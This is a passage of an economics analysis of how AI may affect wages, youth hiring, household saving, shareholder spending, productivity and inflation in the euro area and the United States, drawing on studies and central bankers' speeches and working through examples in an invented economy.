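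AI can lower the labour share without replacing any workers. Suppose a chipmaker in the invented economy earns an extra €10 billion because other firms are building data centres. Total income rises from €1,000 billion to €1,010 billion while workers still receive €600 billion, so the labour share falls from 60% to 59.4%. Owners gain, as they do on Panetta's automation path, but no machine has taken over a worker's task, so workers have no new reason to fear for their jobs. Precautionary saving, which is a good part of Panetta's argument, therefore need not rise.

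Conversely, a firm can automate a good deal of work without changing its labour share. If an insurer replaces 50 clerks with five highly paid engineers and its wage bill stays the same, its labour share doesn't move.

To separate AI from everything else, researchers compare people whose work AI can do with people of the same age whose work it can't.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known comparison, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), used anonymous payroll records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. The latest version's sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*.

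The economists first ranked occupations by exposure to AI. One of their rankings uses a measure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which gives a task full weight if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Exposure in this sense depends on what AI could do, whether or not an employer uses it.

In November 2025 they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for shocks that hit a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers was stable. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used a simpler measure without that adjustment and put the gap at 19% in June 2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

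The 19% is a gap between two groups of workers aged 22 to 25, not a fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number working in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Employment in the first group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the second (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A little over half of the gap comes from the fall in the first group, and the rest comes from growth in the second.

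Young people's employment in the exposed jobs fell mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Employers did not dismiss more of them, and base pay in those jobs hardly changed, though this measure leaves out bonuses and shares. The fall was mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

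Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the kind of knowledge a job requires may explain the difference between ages. A junior accountant who learned the rules from a textbook competes with software that was, in effect, trained on the same textbook, while a colleague with 15 years' experience of difficult clients knows things that nobody has written down.

They found no widespread displacement across the economy. Total US employment has grown by around 6% since late 2022, according to GPA, and the most exposed occupations have grown too.

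### How much of the gap comes from AI

Several features of the gap fit AI better than the alternatives. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes expensive credit a less likely cause. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work. A general slump in graduate hiring would also not obviously spare the occupations in which AI mostly helps people.

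But the same economists list reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it opened before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but have become more sensitive to the method of calculation. The economists describe their results as patterns and decline to say how much of the gap AI caused.

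The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) sums up the objection about timing. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, dates the start of similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain to 2022, but ChatGPT was available for only one month of that year. The Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern against public data. They calculated the difference in employment growth between exposed and other jobs among young workers, then subtracted the same difference among older workers. By this measure, employment of young workers in exposed industries fell about 16% behind in administrative data on private employers, which run to the end of 2025. In a monthly household survey that runs to September 2026, the gap was about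 12%, but it shrank to 2%, which could easily be chance, when they weighted each combination of occupation and state equally.

The same method shows a gap of about 15% in the recession that began in 2001 and its aftermath, and 18% in the one that began in 2008, both before employers had generative AI. Firms that want to save money often stop hiring first, which hurts young people most, whatever the cause.

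In those two recessions, employment in exposed industries fell for older workers too, whereas in the recent episode it seems to have risen slightly. The US economy was also growing throughout the recent episode, and the gap is outside the usual range for periods without a downturn. But when Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, they got an equally striking gap about 12% of the time. The public data provide stronger evidence that a gap exists than for any explanation of it.

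### Graduates who find other work

A young person who does not get a job exposed to AI may still find another one. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at US unemployment from June to August 2026. They chose the summer because new graduates are looking for work then, and 2026 because it might be the first year in which enough employers used AI for an effect to show.

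Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Official unemployment counts only people who are actively looking for work, so they also counted those who said they wanted a job. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

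The results look worse for graduates in the fields that AI affects most. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates with the most exposed degrees have an initial employment rate 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Part of the loss in earnings comes from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

These findings are compatible. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so she isn't counted in the unemployment rate. She also doesn't lower the average pay of programmers, which is what a study of base pay in exposed occupations would measure. Her loss shows only in data that follow her from her degree to her job. Such data are more useful to a central bank because her spending depends on her own pay rather than programmers' pay.

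### The missing white-collar jobs

A wider estimate, reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), covers white-collar workers of all ages. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute the gap to people whom firms never hired, and name AI as a possible cause.

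Unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count, the figure of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumed trend. Suppose there were 40 million white-collar jobs before the pandemic. Six years of growth at 1.5% a year would then produce about 1.3 million more jobs than growth at 1% a year. A small change in the assumed trend can therefore create or remove most of the missing jobs. Many companies also hired too many office staff in 2021 and 2022 and spent the next years correcting this.

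The estimate is still consistent with the payroll study on how the change happens. If firms adjust by not hiring, unemployment benefit claims and layoff announcements will show little of the change, and a central bank that waits for them could miss the early part of Panetta's automation path. In November, Michael Barr saw "relatively little displacement" so far, Reuters reported, but also signs of AI replacing younger workers in some sectors.

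### What European studies find

In a March speech, *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026) said there was little evidence that AI had substantially affected jobs in the euro area. ECB economists had analysed a regular survey of firms, with about 5,000 in the round he described. They found that using AI neither raised nor lowered the number of people firms employed, and that intensive use was associated with higher employment among those using it for research and development. In another study he cited, AI made EU firms more productive without reducing their staff.

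Such comparisons can mislead because firms that are growing anyway may be more willing to try AI, and their growth would hide jobs that AI removes. Very large companies gave the ECB a gloomier picture. They named AI-assisted changes to their work processes as one of the main reasons they expected little employment growth, even though business was improving. These companies may be ahead of others in using AI, or they may prefer to blame AI rather than weak demand for their products.

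Studies of single countries also have conflicting results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts, and a Danish one with no visible effect on total employment. According to Meng and Chen, other Danish research finds no decline for young workers that researchers can trace to employers' use of AI. In France, firms hire fewer young people on permanent contracts for highly exposed jobs, but end fewer of those contracts.

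The French pattern would make sense in countries where dismissing permanent staff is expensive, because employers there can save money more easily by leaving a post empty than by removing the person in it. If AI does replace work in the euro area, young people may struggle to get a first contract well before people with secure jobs notice any effect.

What these results mean depends on how intensively firms use AI. In the ECB's survey, two thirds of firms had employees who used AI, but only 7% of firms used it significantly. With so little use, a finding of no effect on employment is better evidence of how early Europe is in adopting AI than of what AI will do once firms have reorganised their work.

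### Large and small firms

Panetta expected that larger companies might adopt AI faster, and the survey partly supports this. Employees used AI in almost 90% of firms with at least 250 staff, but in only 60% of firms with fewer than ten. For significant use, however, Lane reported little difference between small and large firms. A bakery whose owner asks a chatbot to draft emails and a bank that has rebuilt its loan department around AI both count as users, and larger firms' lead so far seems to be mostly in light use like the bakery's.

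Small and medium-sized firms expected to put an average of 9% of their 2026 investment into AI, the same as large ones. The smaller firms that already used AI heavily planned to devote a larger share of their investment to it than large companies did. Most of these smaller firms were service businesses owned by one person or family.

Access to money could still separate profitable firms from weaker ones. Firms that invest from past profits are more likely to use AI, while firms that plan to invest in AI worry more about access to finance than other firms. A profitable company can pay for new software and the months staff need to learn it, but a weaker rival may have to pass up a profitable investment and fall further behind.

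Share prices and company accounts give only slight evidence that heavy users of AI are increasing their lead over other firms. Since 2023, listed European firms in AI-intensive sectors have increased revenue faster and had better profit margins than others. But the difference is much smaller without banks and other financial companies, whose profits probably come more from higher interest rates than from AI.

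Competition among the companies that sell AI may matter more than competition among those that use it. Barr said in November that gains would spread widely if AI became "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", but would go to the owners of a few winning companies if the market became concentrated. Suppose an accounting firm saves €1,000 a month with an AI assistant. If several suppliers offer equally good assistants, the price may fall to €100, which leaves €900 for the firm, its staff and its clients. If there were only one supplier, it could charge €900 and leave them €100.

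### Gains that leave the country

A European accounting firm's AI supplier is often American, so the supplier's share of the gain goes abroad. Suppose AI lets firms in the invented economy sell €20 billion more, and they pay €5 billion of this to foreign suppliers. Workers and owners at home then have €15 billion to divide. If suppliers faced less competition, they might charge €15 billion, leaving only €5 billion for workers and owners.

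The labour share would not show the difference, because a firm deducts licence fees before dividing the rest between wages and profits. Workers could keep 60% of national income in both cases, even though three quarters of the gain leaves the country in the second. A central bank that wants to know who benefits in the euro area has to look at the balance of payments as well as the labour share.

Lane pointed out that euro area payments for the use of US intellectual property rose fivefold over the decade to 2025. This overstates the role of AI, since most of that decade came before generative AI. Part of the increase probably also reflects American groups with subsidiaries in Ireland, which use these payments to move profits to their US parent companies and save tax. The figure still shows how easily income from software moves from the euro area to the United States.

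Some of the gains that go to American companies come back to Europe, because Europeans own shares in those companies. Banks, funds, other companies and households in the euro area have all increased their holdings of US technology shares. The seven largest technology companies, among them Nvidia and Microsoft, make up roughly 40% of the S&P 500, so an Italian who puts €100 into a fund that tracks the index has about €40 in those seven. ASML and SAP, the two European companies that drive much of the technology sector's performance, make up only about 4% of the broad index of European shares.

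These holdings return part of the gains to Europe but change who gets them. The fees reduce the gains that European workers and firms could have shared, while the dividends and higher share prices benefit people with savings to invest. By Panetta's argument, such a shift would weaken consumption, although Europe's labour share had not changed.

The United States does not keep all the gains from AI. It imports far more high-tech goods than it exports, and many of the large companies in the AI supply chain are in Taiwan, South Korea and China.

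### Lane's scenario for European investment

In his July speech, Lane described a scenario in which Europe loses investment as well as fees. AI production stays in the United States, and firms in China adopt AI faster than firms in Europe. Investors move money to both countries because they expect better returns there, so investment in Europe declines. European firms can still become more productive by licensing foreign AI, so incomes in Europe could be high even though firms build little there.

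Europeans would have high incomes and little use for their savings at home, which would put downward pressure on the neutral interest rate in Europe. They would lend their savings abroad, and the euro area would sell more to the rest of the world than it bought.

The invented economy suggests why investment would matter more than the fees. On the new-task path, households spend part of their gains, leaving firms with €7 billion of new output to sell to other buyers. If the owners' €5 billion goes abroad, that amount rises by only €1 billion, to €8 billion, because the owners would have saved most of the money anyway. But if an investment boom that could have absorbed the €7 billion takes place in Texas, firms still have to find buyers for all of it. A country's workers could therefore gain from AI while demand there remained weak.

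Lane thought parts of the scenario fitted what was already happening, such as purchases of US technology shares and payments for intellectual property. He added that Chinese products increasingly compete with European ones in medium-tech and high-tech industries. The investment figures in his March speech, however, show Europe falling behind but not declining.

| Digital investment | Euro area | United States |
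|---|---|---|
| In 2025, compared with 2014 | Just over 60% higher | More than twice as high |
| Share of total investment, 2024 | 12.4% | 24.3% |
| Share of total investment, 2025 | 13.0% | 27.3% |

Digital investment in the euro area grew strongly in 2025, and firms planned to spend more on AI over the following year. Money could still be leaving other kinds of European investment, but so far the scenario is more a risk than an account of what is happening.

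Slow adoption could also hurt countries through trade. Lane cited *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD paper by Francesco Filippucci and colleagues on how differences in the speed of adoption affect countries. Late adopters can benefit because early adopters sell them cheaper goods. But their own firms still produce less efficiently, so they may also lose sales on world markets, and production and income would then move to other countries.

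Both effects can reach the same family. If American software becomes cheaper, inflation falls and an Italian household's real wages rise. But if the household's main earner works for an Italian software company that has lost its customers to an American rival, the family may be worse off overall. Lane made a similar point in March, warning that American progress could push euro-area firms out of technology-intensive industries and offset the benefit of cheaper imports.

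Cheaper imports and lost customers both lower euro-area inflation, but only lost customers weaken demand. Panetta mentioned trade, capital flows and exchange rates only briefly in September, but they may matter as much as the division between wages and profits for a region that mostly uses AI developed elsewhere.

### Which of Panetta's paths is under way

There is evidence for both paths, sometimes within one market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research that found demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT came out, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. On one platform, writers' monthly earnings had dropped by 5.2% within four months. Freelancers have no contract that protects their pay, which may be why their incomes changed faster than employees' base pay.

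In the United States, owners are gaining faster than workers, as they would on the automation path. But total employment has grown, older workers in jobs exposed to AI have kept their jobs, and the clearest losses are among people under 26. This looks most like a boom in profits with a partial hiring freeze for beginners. In the euro area, it is too early to identify either path, because few firms use AI enough to have changed what their workers do.

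The hiring freeze alone is too small to affect inflation much. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs earn 2% of all wages in the invented economy, or €12 billion. If their pay as a group is 19% lower than it would have been, they lose about €2.3 billion and spend €1.8 billion less. Inflation falls by about 0.04 percentage points, and by less if many of them find other work. The effect would become noticeable only if the freeze spread to older workers or frightened them into saving.

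The shift in income from workers to owners could matter far more than the lost jobs. The US labour share is 52.8%, which is 2.8 points below its average for this decade. The same shift in the invented economy would move €28 billion from workers to owners. If workers again spend 80 cents of an extra euro and owners 20, consumption would be about €17 billion lower and inflation about a third of a percentage point lower, some nine times the effect of the lost jobs. This is an upper limit on AI's effect through the labour share, because other forces have also pushed that share down.

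## Whether households spend expected gains or save against job loss

That upper limit of a third of a percentage point depends on the assumption that workers spend 60 cents more of an extra euro than owners do. In most economists' estimates, the difference between poorer and richer households is well below that. The evidence on timing also complicates Panetta's argument. Most households seem to wait until they receive money before they spend it, whereas shareholders can feel richer years before the profits arrive.

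### How much of a windfall households spend

The Bank of Italy has twice asked thousands of Italian households how much they would spend if they unexpectedly received a refund worth a month's income. *Reported MPC and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Jappelli and Pistaferri, 2020) reports that the average share, known as the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), was 48% in 2010 and 47% in 2016. About one household in six would have spent everything, and more than one in five nothing.

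Jappelli and Pistaferri ranked households by cash on hand, which is a month's income plus financial assets, minus consumer debt. A household at the 10th percentile would spend about 22 cents more of each euro than one at the 90th. Part of this difference may come from temperament, because impatient people spend windfalls and also save little. To account for this, the two economists took the 1,618 households that answered in both years and checked how each one's answer changed when its cash on hand did. The difference shrank to 12 cents. The 22-cent difference still matters when money moves between people, because impatient recipients spend it too.

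In an ECB survey carried out mostly in 2017, households answered a similar question about a lottery win and said they would spend an average of 46% of it within a year. Albacete, Fessler and Pekanov found that the average ranged from 33% in the Netherlands to 57% in Lithuania. Households with the least cash on hand would spend about 59%, and those with the most about 42%. Income mattered less than cash. In a simulation, a government transfer raised consumption by only 11% more when it went to the tenth of households with the lowest incomes than when it went to the tenth with the highest.

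People may not spend what they tell an interviewer they will. Jappelli and Pistaferri cite a survey of American workers who planned to spend 14% of a temporary tax cut in 2011 and later reported spending 36%. Evidence from a real tax change in Italy that year is more reassuring. Surico and Trezzi (2015), in *Consumer Spending and Property Taxes*, estimated that each euro of the new property tax changed households' spending by about 5 cents on non-durable goods and services and 43 cents on durable goods. The total of 48 cents is almost exactly what Italians said they would spend from each euro of the imaginary refund, though some of that agreement may be luck.

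*MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets* (Fagereng, Holm and Natvik, 2021) uses Norwegian tax records to work out how much lottery winners spent, based on changes in their income, debts and assets. Winners spent about half of the money in the year they won it and about 90% within five years. Those with fewer liquid assets, which people can quickly turn into cash, spent more. Among winners with similar liquid assets, total wealth made no clear difference. A family with a valuable house and an empty bank account therefore spends a prize more like a poor family than a rich one.

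*Five Facts about MPCs* (Boehm, Fize and Jaravel, 2025) reports a May 2022 experiment in which about 1,000 randomly chosen people in France received prepaid cards worth €300. The economists compared the recipients' bank records with those of about 90,000 other households. People whose cards had no expiry date spent 23% of the money within a month, and the economists found no further increase in spending after that. Even households with liquid savings of more than two months' income spent a good part of the money.

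Early studies of American tax rebates produced much higher estimates, with people spending 50% to 90% of the money within three months. These studies compared households that received their rebates at different times, but the comparison was flawed because it sometimes used households that had already been paid as the benchmark for those paid later. Boehm and colleagues report that newer methods give an estimate of about 25%.

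### Losses and expected income

People's response to a windfall is a poor guide to the automation path, on which workers lose income. In British, Dutch and American surveys that Jappelli and Pistaferri review, people said they would cut spending more after a loss than they would raise it after an equal gain. Poorer households also reacted more strongly than richer ones to losses, but about the same to gains. This makes sense, since a family without savings has little choice but to spend less when its income falls. The difference between workers and owners could therefore be wider on the automation path than answers to the Italian refund question suggest.

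The effect on spending also depends on which workers lose income. In Austria, Albacete and colleagues found that people in financial services would spend 40 cents of an extra euro, while people in the arts would spend 59. Finance is among the industries most exposed to AI, so lower pay there might reduce consumption by less than the same loss elsewhere. But the clearest job losses so far are among people under 26, who probably spend more of each extra euro than older workers do. In Norway, the share of prize money that lottery winners spent was about 15 percentage points higher for those under 39 than for those over 63.

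On the new-task path, inflation rises early only if workers spend their gains in advance. Payments that people know about beforehand provide a test. Americans generally knew that their tax rebates were coming, yet those who received the money first increased their spending first. This would not have happened if everyone had adjusted their spending when the government announced the rebates. Alaska pays its residents a predictable yearly dividend from its oil fund, and the economist Lorenz Kueng found that they also spend much of it when it arrives. The response was strongest among people with high incomes, perhaps because poor planning does them little harm.

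This supports Lane's doubt that households would spend AI gains early, but does not prove it, because a rebate of a few hundred dollars is hardly worth planning for. Someone who expects her salary to be a fifth higher in five years might take out a larger mortgage now, if her bank also expects the raise.

### A lasting change in income

A household that receives €1,000 once and spreads it over 25 years spends €40 a year, ignoring interest. If it receives an extra €1,000 every year, it can spend all of it each year. By this reasoning, both workers and owners would spend nearly all of a lasting gain from AI, so consumption would depend little on which of them received it.

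The rich don't behave this way. Sufi, an economist at the University of Chicago, uses older estimates of the share of income that American households save. Households between the 60th and 80th percentiles of income saved about 17%, the top fifth 24%, the top 5% 37% and the top 1% 51%. Some people in the top group were having an unusually good year, which exaggerates the differences. But Ludwig Straub of Harvard found that consumption also rises less than one for one with people's average income over time. The very rich may want to leave money to their children or have run out of things they want to buy.

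The effect of a lasting shift therefore depends on how far up the income scale the gains go. The top fifth of households spend only about 6 cents less of each euro than those between the 60th and 80th percentiles, but the top 1% spend 34 cents less. These figures are averages over all of a household's income, so they are only a rough guide to how much of an extra euro it would spend.

The table applies the estimates to the €20 billion that separates Panetta's two paths in the invented economy.

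| Basis for the difference in spending | Difference per euro | Fall in consumption | Fall in inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60 cents | €12 billion | 0.24 points |
| US saving rates, top 1% against 60th to 80th percentiles | 34 cents | €6.8 billion | 0.14 points |
| Italian survey, more against less cash on hand | 22 cents | €4.4 billion | 0.09 points |
| Euro-area survey, most against least cash on hand | 17 cents | €3.4 billion | 0.07 points |
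| Italian survey, same households over time | 12 cents | €2.4 billion | 0.05 points |

Applying the measured differences to the fall in the American labour share lowers the upper limit from a third of a point to between 0.07 and 0.2 points. None of the studies compares workers with owners directly, and many people are both. Still, who gains seems to have a real but modest first-round effect, which a central bank could easily miss among the effects of energy prices and wage settlements.

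### What inequality does to total demand

Economists who study inequality and demand mostly reach a similar conclusion about the short run. In *Inequality and Aggregate Demand*, Auclert and Rognlie model an economy in which households differ in income and savings. They find that more inequality lowers spending at first, because people with lower incomes tend to spend more of an extra euro, but that the effect is small.

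In the long run, the cause of the inequality matters more. If some people earn more than others throughout their lives, the effect on output remains small in the model. The effect can be large if inequality rises because everyone's income becomes riskier, since households then save more to protect themselves. AI could cause either kind of inequality, by permanently raising the pay of a few specialists or by leaving most office workers unsure whether they will have a job in three years. The second possibility is much closer to Panetta's worry about the automation path.

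The damage is greater when a central bank cannot or will not cut interest rates. Auclert and Rognlie explain in Equitable Growth's *Income inequality and aggregate demand in the United States* that firms then expect to employ fewer people and invest less, which lowers incomes further.

*Aggregate Demand and the Top 1 Percent* (Auclert and Rognlie, 2017) estimates that the growing income share of America's top 1% since the 1980s can explain a fall of 0.45 to 0.85 percentage points in long-run real interest rates. Part of this comes from saving by top earners, and part from precautionary saving by people whose incomes fell behind. Spread over about 35 years, the fall is only one or two hundredths of a percentage point a year. If AI lowered rates that slowly, it would matter for estimates of the neutral rate but hardly for the next rate decision.

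Lee (2020), in *Business Cycles and Earnings Inequality*, finds a larger short-run effect. Lee built a quarterly measure of US earnings inequality and found that after earnings unexpectedly shifted from the bottom to the top, total demand fell substantially before recovering. Changes in inequality are hard to separate from their causes, so this result is a reason to be cautious about the small estimates but not to replace them.

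How the savings of the rich are used matters as much as their size. Since the early 1980s, the top 1% of Americans have saved more each year than they did before, by 3 to 4% of national income, according to *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020). In the invented economy, that would be €30 billion to €40 billion a year, more than all the AI gains. But US investment did not rise. Other households and the government borrowed the money and spent it.

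In a later version that uses tax records from 1963 to 2019, Mian and colleagues traced these savings through banks and funds to the final borrowers. The money financed much of the growth in middle-class debt before 2008 and in federal debt afterwards. This lending from richer to poorer people kept demand up for decades.

Borrowers eventually have to pay interest to lenders who spend little of it, which reduces overall spending. The same economists call this "indebted demand" in Equitable Growth's *Understanding the macroeconomic consequences of rising income and wealth inequality*. Demand can then hold up only if interest rates fall and make the debts cheaper to service. Concentrated AI gains could follow this pattern once data-centre construction slows. Owners would lend their savings to households and governments, so spending might weaken only years later, when the borrowers had to cut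 back.

### Why Europeans already save more

AI is unlikely to have started the rise in saving that Panetta, in July, blamed on uncertainty. Euro-area households saved an average of about 13% of their disposable income between 1999 and 2019, according to *The household saving rate revisited* (Dimou, Flaccadoro and Gareis, 2025). The rate began to rise again in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released, reached 15.4% by mid-2024, and then stayed near that level.

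The three ECB economists found several ordinary reasons for the high saving. People were slow to raise their spending as their incomes grew, inflation reduced the real value of their wealth, and higher interest rates made saving more attractive. Governments had also given households money to help with energy bills. Later, wages caught up with earlier price rises, which kept saving high even as interest rates fell.

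One of the ECB economists' explanations supports Panetta's argument about distribution. Income from interest, dividends, rents and self-employment grew strongly between 2022 and 2024. They think this probably raised the saving rate, because such income goes disproportionately to richer households, which save more of it. AI could raise saving in the same way if it also shifts income towards richer households.

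These causes do not explain the whole increase, and worry may explain some of the rest. In November 2025, about half of respondents to the ECB's Consumer Expectations Survey said that protecting themselves against unpredictable income influenced their saving. About as many cited possible changes in taxes or benefits.

### How much worried households cut back

*Consumption and saving amid uncertainty* (Dimou, Dossche and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey to compare people who find their household's financial future hard to predict with people who find it easier. The comparison allows a rough estimate of how fear of job loss could affect spending and saving.

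| Planned response to uncertainty | Hard to predict | Easier to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce spending | 53% | 42% |
| Delay major purchases | 37% | 26% |
| Look for extra income or change career plans | 35% | 22% |

After accounting for personal characteristics and country, households with uncertain finances spent around €100 a month less on non-durable goods and services and almost €100 less on durable goods, together nearly a tenth of average monthly spending. People with higher incomes also spent less when their finances were uncertain, which matters because AI threatens well-paid office jobs.

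Uncertain households may differ from others in ways the survey does not measure, but an experiment produced a similar result. Olivier Coibion and colleagues gave randomly chosen European households different information about the economic outlook. Those who became more uncertain as a result spent less in the following months.

Fear of losing a job is only one source of uncertainty. Among employed people who thought they were relatively likely to lose their jobs, 35% found their finances hard to predict, compared with 25% of those who felt safer. If AI made the safer half of workers as worried as the other half, another one in ten of them would become uncertain and spend about €200 a month less, which would lower spending across all workers by just under half a percent. In the invented economy, spending would fall by less than €3 billion, about half the precautionary saving assumed earlier,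 and inflation would fall by roughly 0.05 percentage points.

That figure could be far too low in a wave of layoffs. The survey compares people in fairly normal times, when even those who worry about losing their jobs can expect to find another. If people believed that AI was eliminating their whole occupation, they might save much more, because a few months' savings would no longer be enough.

### What surveys show about AI

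Surveys so far provide better evidence on the use of AI than on whether it leads households to save. The share of euro-area workers who use AI at work doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, and users say it saves them a median of three hours a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). ECB economists drew the figures from the Consumer Expectations Survey. Three hours is 7.5% of a 40-hour week, but an employee who finishes her reports early has no more to spend unless her employer raises her salary or she finds other paid work.

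The ECB has used the same survey to study how tariffs, war and job worries affect consumers. *CES insights*, its list of these studies, had no title about AI and saving as of July 2026. The link between AI and precautionary saving in the euro area therefore rests mainly on evidence about uncertainty from other causes.

American workers had grown more pessimistic about finding new jobs by 2025. In August that year, respondents to the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations put their chance of finding a job within three months of losing their current one at 44.9% on average, then the lowest since the survey began in 2013. The figure doesn't show why they were pessimistic, and hiring was weak for several reasons besides AI. But this kind of pessimism encourages precautionary saving, because a longer job search costs more.

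Some workers may respond to the risk of job loss by training. In an experiment in Germany, Philipp Lergetporer, Katharina Wedel and Katharina Werner told randomly chosen people how easily machines could do their jobs. This made them more concerned about their professional future and more willing to train, especially in the jobs most open to automation. The economists did not measure saving, but training and the time off for it cost money, so a worried worker might spend her savings on a course instead of adding to them.

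### Spending by shareholders

While worried workers save, people who own shares may spend more. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek found that when share prices rose, employment and pay increased more in parts of the United States where residents own more shares, particularly in businesses that serve local customers. From this they estimated in 2021 that people spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth.

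Swedish records of individual shareholdings give a similar figure for the wealthy. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi found in 2020 that the richest 30% of households spent about 3% of each extra krona in capital gains, while the poorer half spent about 23%. All groups responded more strongly to dividends. Because wealthy people own most shares, their 3% rate affects total spending far more than the poorer half's rate does.

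Shareholders spend only 3 cents a year for each euro their shares gain, compared with the 40 or 50 cents per euro that people spend from a windfall. But a share price reflects many years of expected profits, so a small rise in annual profit can add much more to the value of the shares. If a company's annual profit rises permanently by €1 and investors value it at 20 times profits, its shares gain €20. The owners then spend an extra 60 cents a year, and they can start as soon as the price rises.

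Owners spending their expected gains could reverse the result of the automation path in its first year. The €25 billion a year they expect would add €500 billion to the value of their shares, and they would spend €15 billion more as a result. Workers would cut their spending by €4 billion, so consumption would increase by €11 billion and inflation would rise to 2.2% instead of falling to 1.9%. This assumes that resident households own all the companies and that investors fully trust the forecast. If residents received only a quarter of the gain in wealth, their extra spending would be just under €4 billion and would roughly cancel the workers' cuts.

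Share ownership is therefore a main reason to expect different results in Europe and the United States. In December 2024, 35% of euro-area consumers owned shares, directly or through funds and private pensions, compared with 62% of Americans, according to *Why do euro area consumers not invest in stocks*, by Christelis, la Franca and colleagues. The European figure excludes employer-sponsored pension plans, while the American one includes some of them, so the true difference is probably smaller. But shares make up less than 10% of the average euro-area household's portfolio.

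A 10% rise in share prices would make US households about $4 trillion richer and raise their spending by about $120 billion a year, or nearly 0.4% of national income. If euro-area households owned shares worth 30% of the area's annual income, the same rise would increase their spending by only about 0.1% of that income. European markets have also gained less from AI. Panetta explained in July that semiconductor companies, whose shares had risen most, have a smaller weight in European indices than in American and some Asian ones.

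Panetta's claim that automation would bring disinflation sooner therefore fits the euro area better than the United States, where shareholders' spending could hide or outweigh workers' caution. But the gains that support that spending can disappear quickly. South Korea's stock market, which depends heavily on companies that make parts for data centres, had fallen by 25% in the few weeks before he spoke. If American shares fell as sharply while workers still feared for their jobs, shareholders and workers would cut their spending at the same time.

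## What AI has done to productivity and prices so far

Share prices can rise before firms make the gains that investors expect. If AI has already raised productive capacity, Warsh's original case for lower interest rates is stronger, but if it has mostly raised spending, those who expect inflation to rise first are right so far. US productivity has clearly improved since 2022, but economists can trace only part of the improvement to AI. AI's effect on computer and electricity prices is easier to see, though it adds little to overall inflation.

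### Output per hour

US output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. On 8 December the bureau raised this figure to 2.4%, as Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reported. It also raised its estimate of growth during the quarter from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%. Such a large revision within five weeks is a good reason not to read much into one quarter.

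Unit labour cost rose by 1.8% over the year. With productivity up by 2.4%, hourly pay must have risen by about 4.2%. Consumer prices rose much faster than unit labour cost, by about 4% in the year to October, according to an estimate by the former Fed economist Riccardo Trezzi reported in *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Rugaber, 2026). Labour costs are therefore not the main source of American inflation, which is what Warsh's argument would predict.

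Unit labour costs fell at an annual rate of 2% in the third quarter, after rising at 0.9% in the second. The change came from productivity growth, which rose from an annual rate of 2.1% to 4.9%, while pay grew at about 3% in both quarters.

Employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, while the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. That combination raises output per hour whether the cause is AI or managers who are nervous about hiring. Factories contributed little to the gain, since their productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3%, according to the first estimate in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

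The euro area has had no comparable improvement. Its output grew by 1.4% in 2025 and employment by about 0.7%, so output per worker rose by only about 0.7%.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

Workers can produce more per hour because they have more equipment or because firms use people and equipment better. Economists separate the two causes like this:

*growth of output per hour = growth of total factor productivity + capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour*

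If capital receives 40% of income and equipment per hour worked grows by 3%, output per hour rises by 1.2% even if nobody finds a better way of working. Economists call this increase in equipment per hour capital deepening.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that much of the recent American growth is of this kind. Output per hour has grown faster than total factor productivity, which has grown modestly. The paper uses a statistical model that sorts past decades into periods of fast and slow productivity growth. At the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% chance that the United States was in a fast period based on output per hour, and a 21% chance based on total factor productivity.

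A low probability does not rule out a boom. When the economists ran the model on data only up to 1997, its results were also inconclusive about the 1990s boom, even though that boom had already begun.

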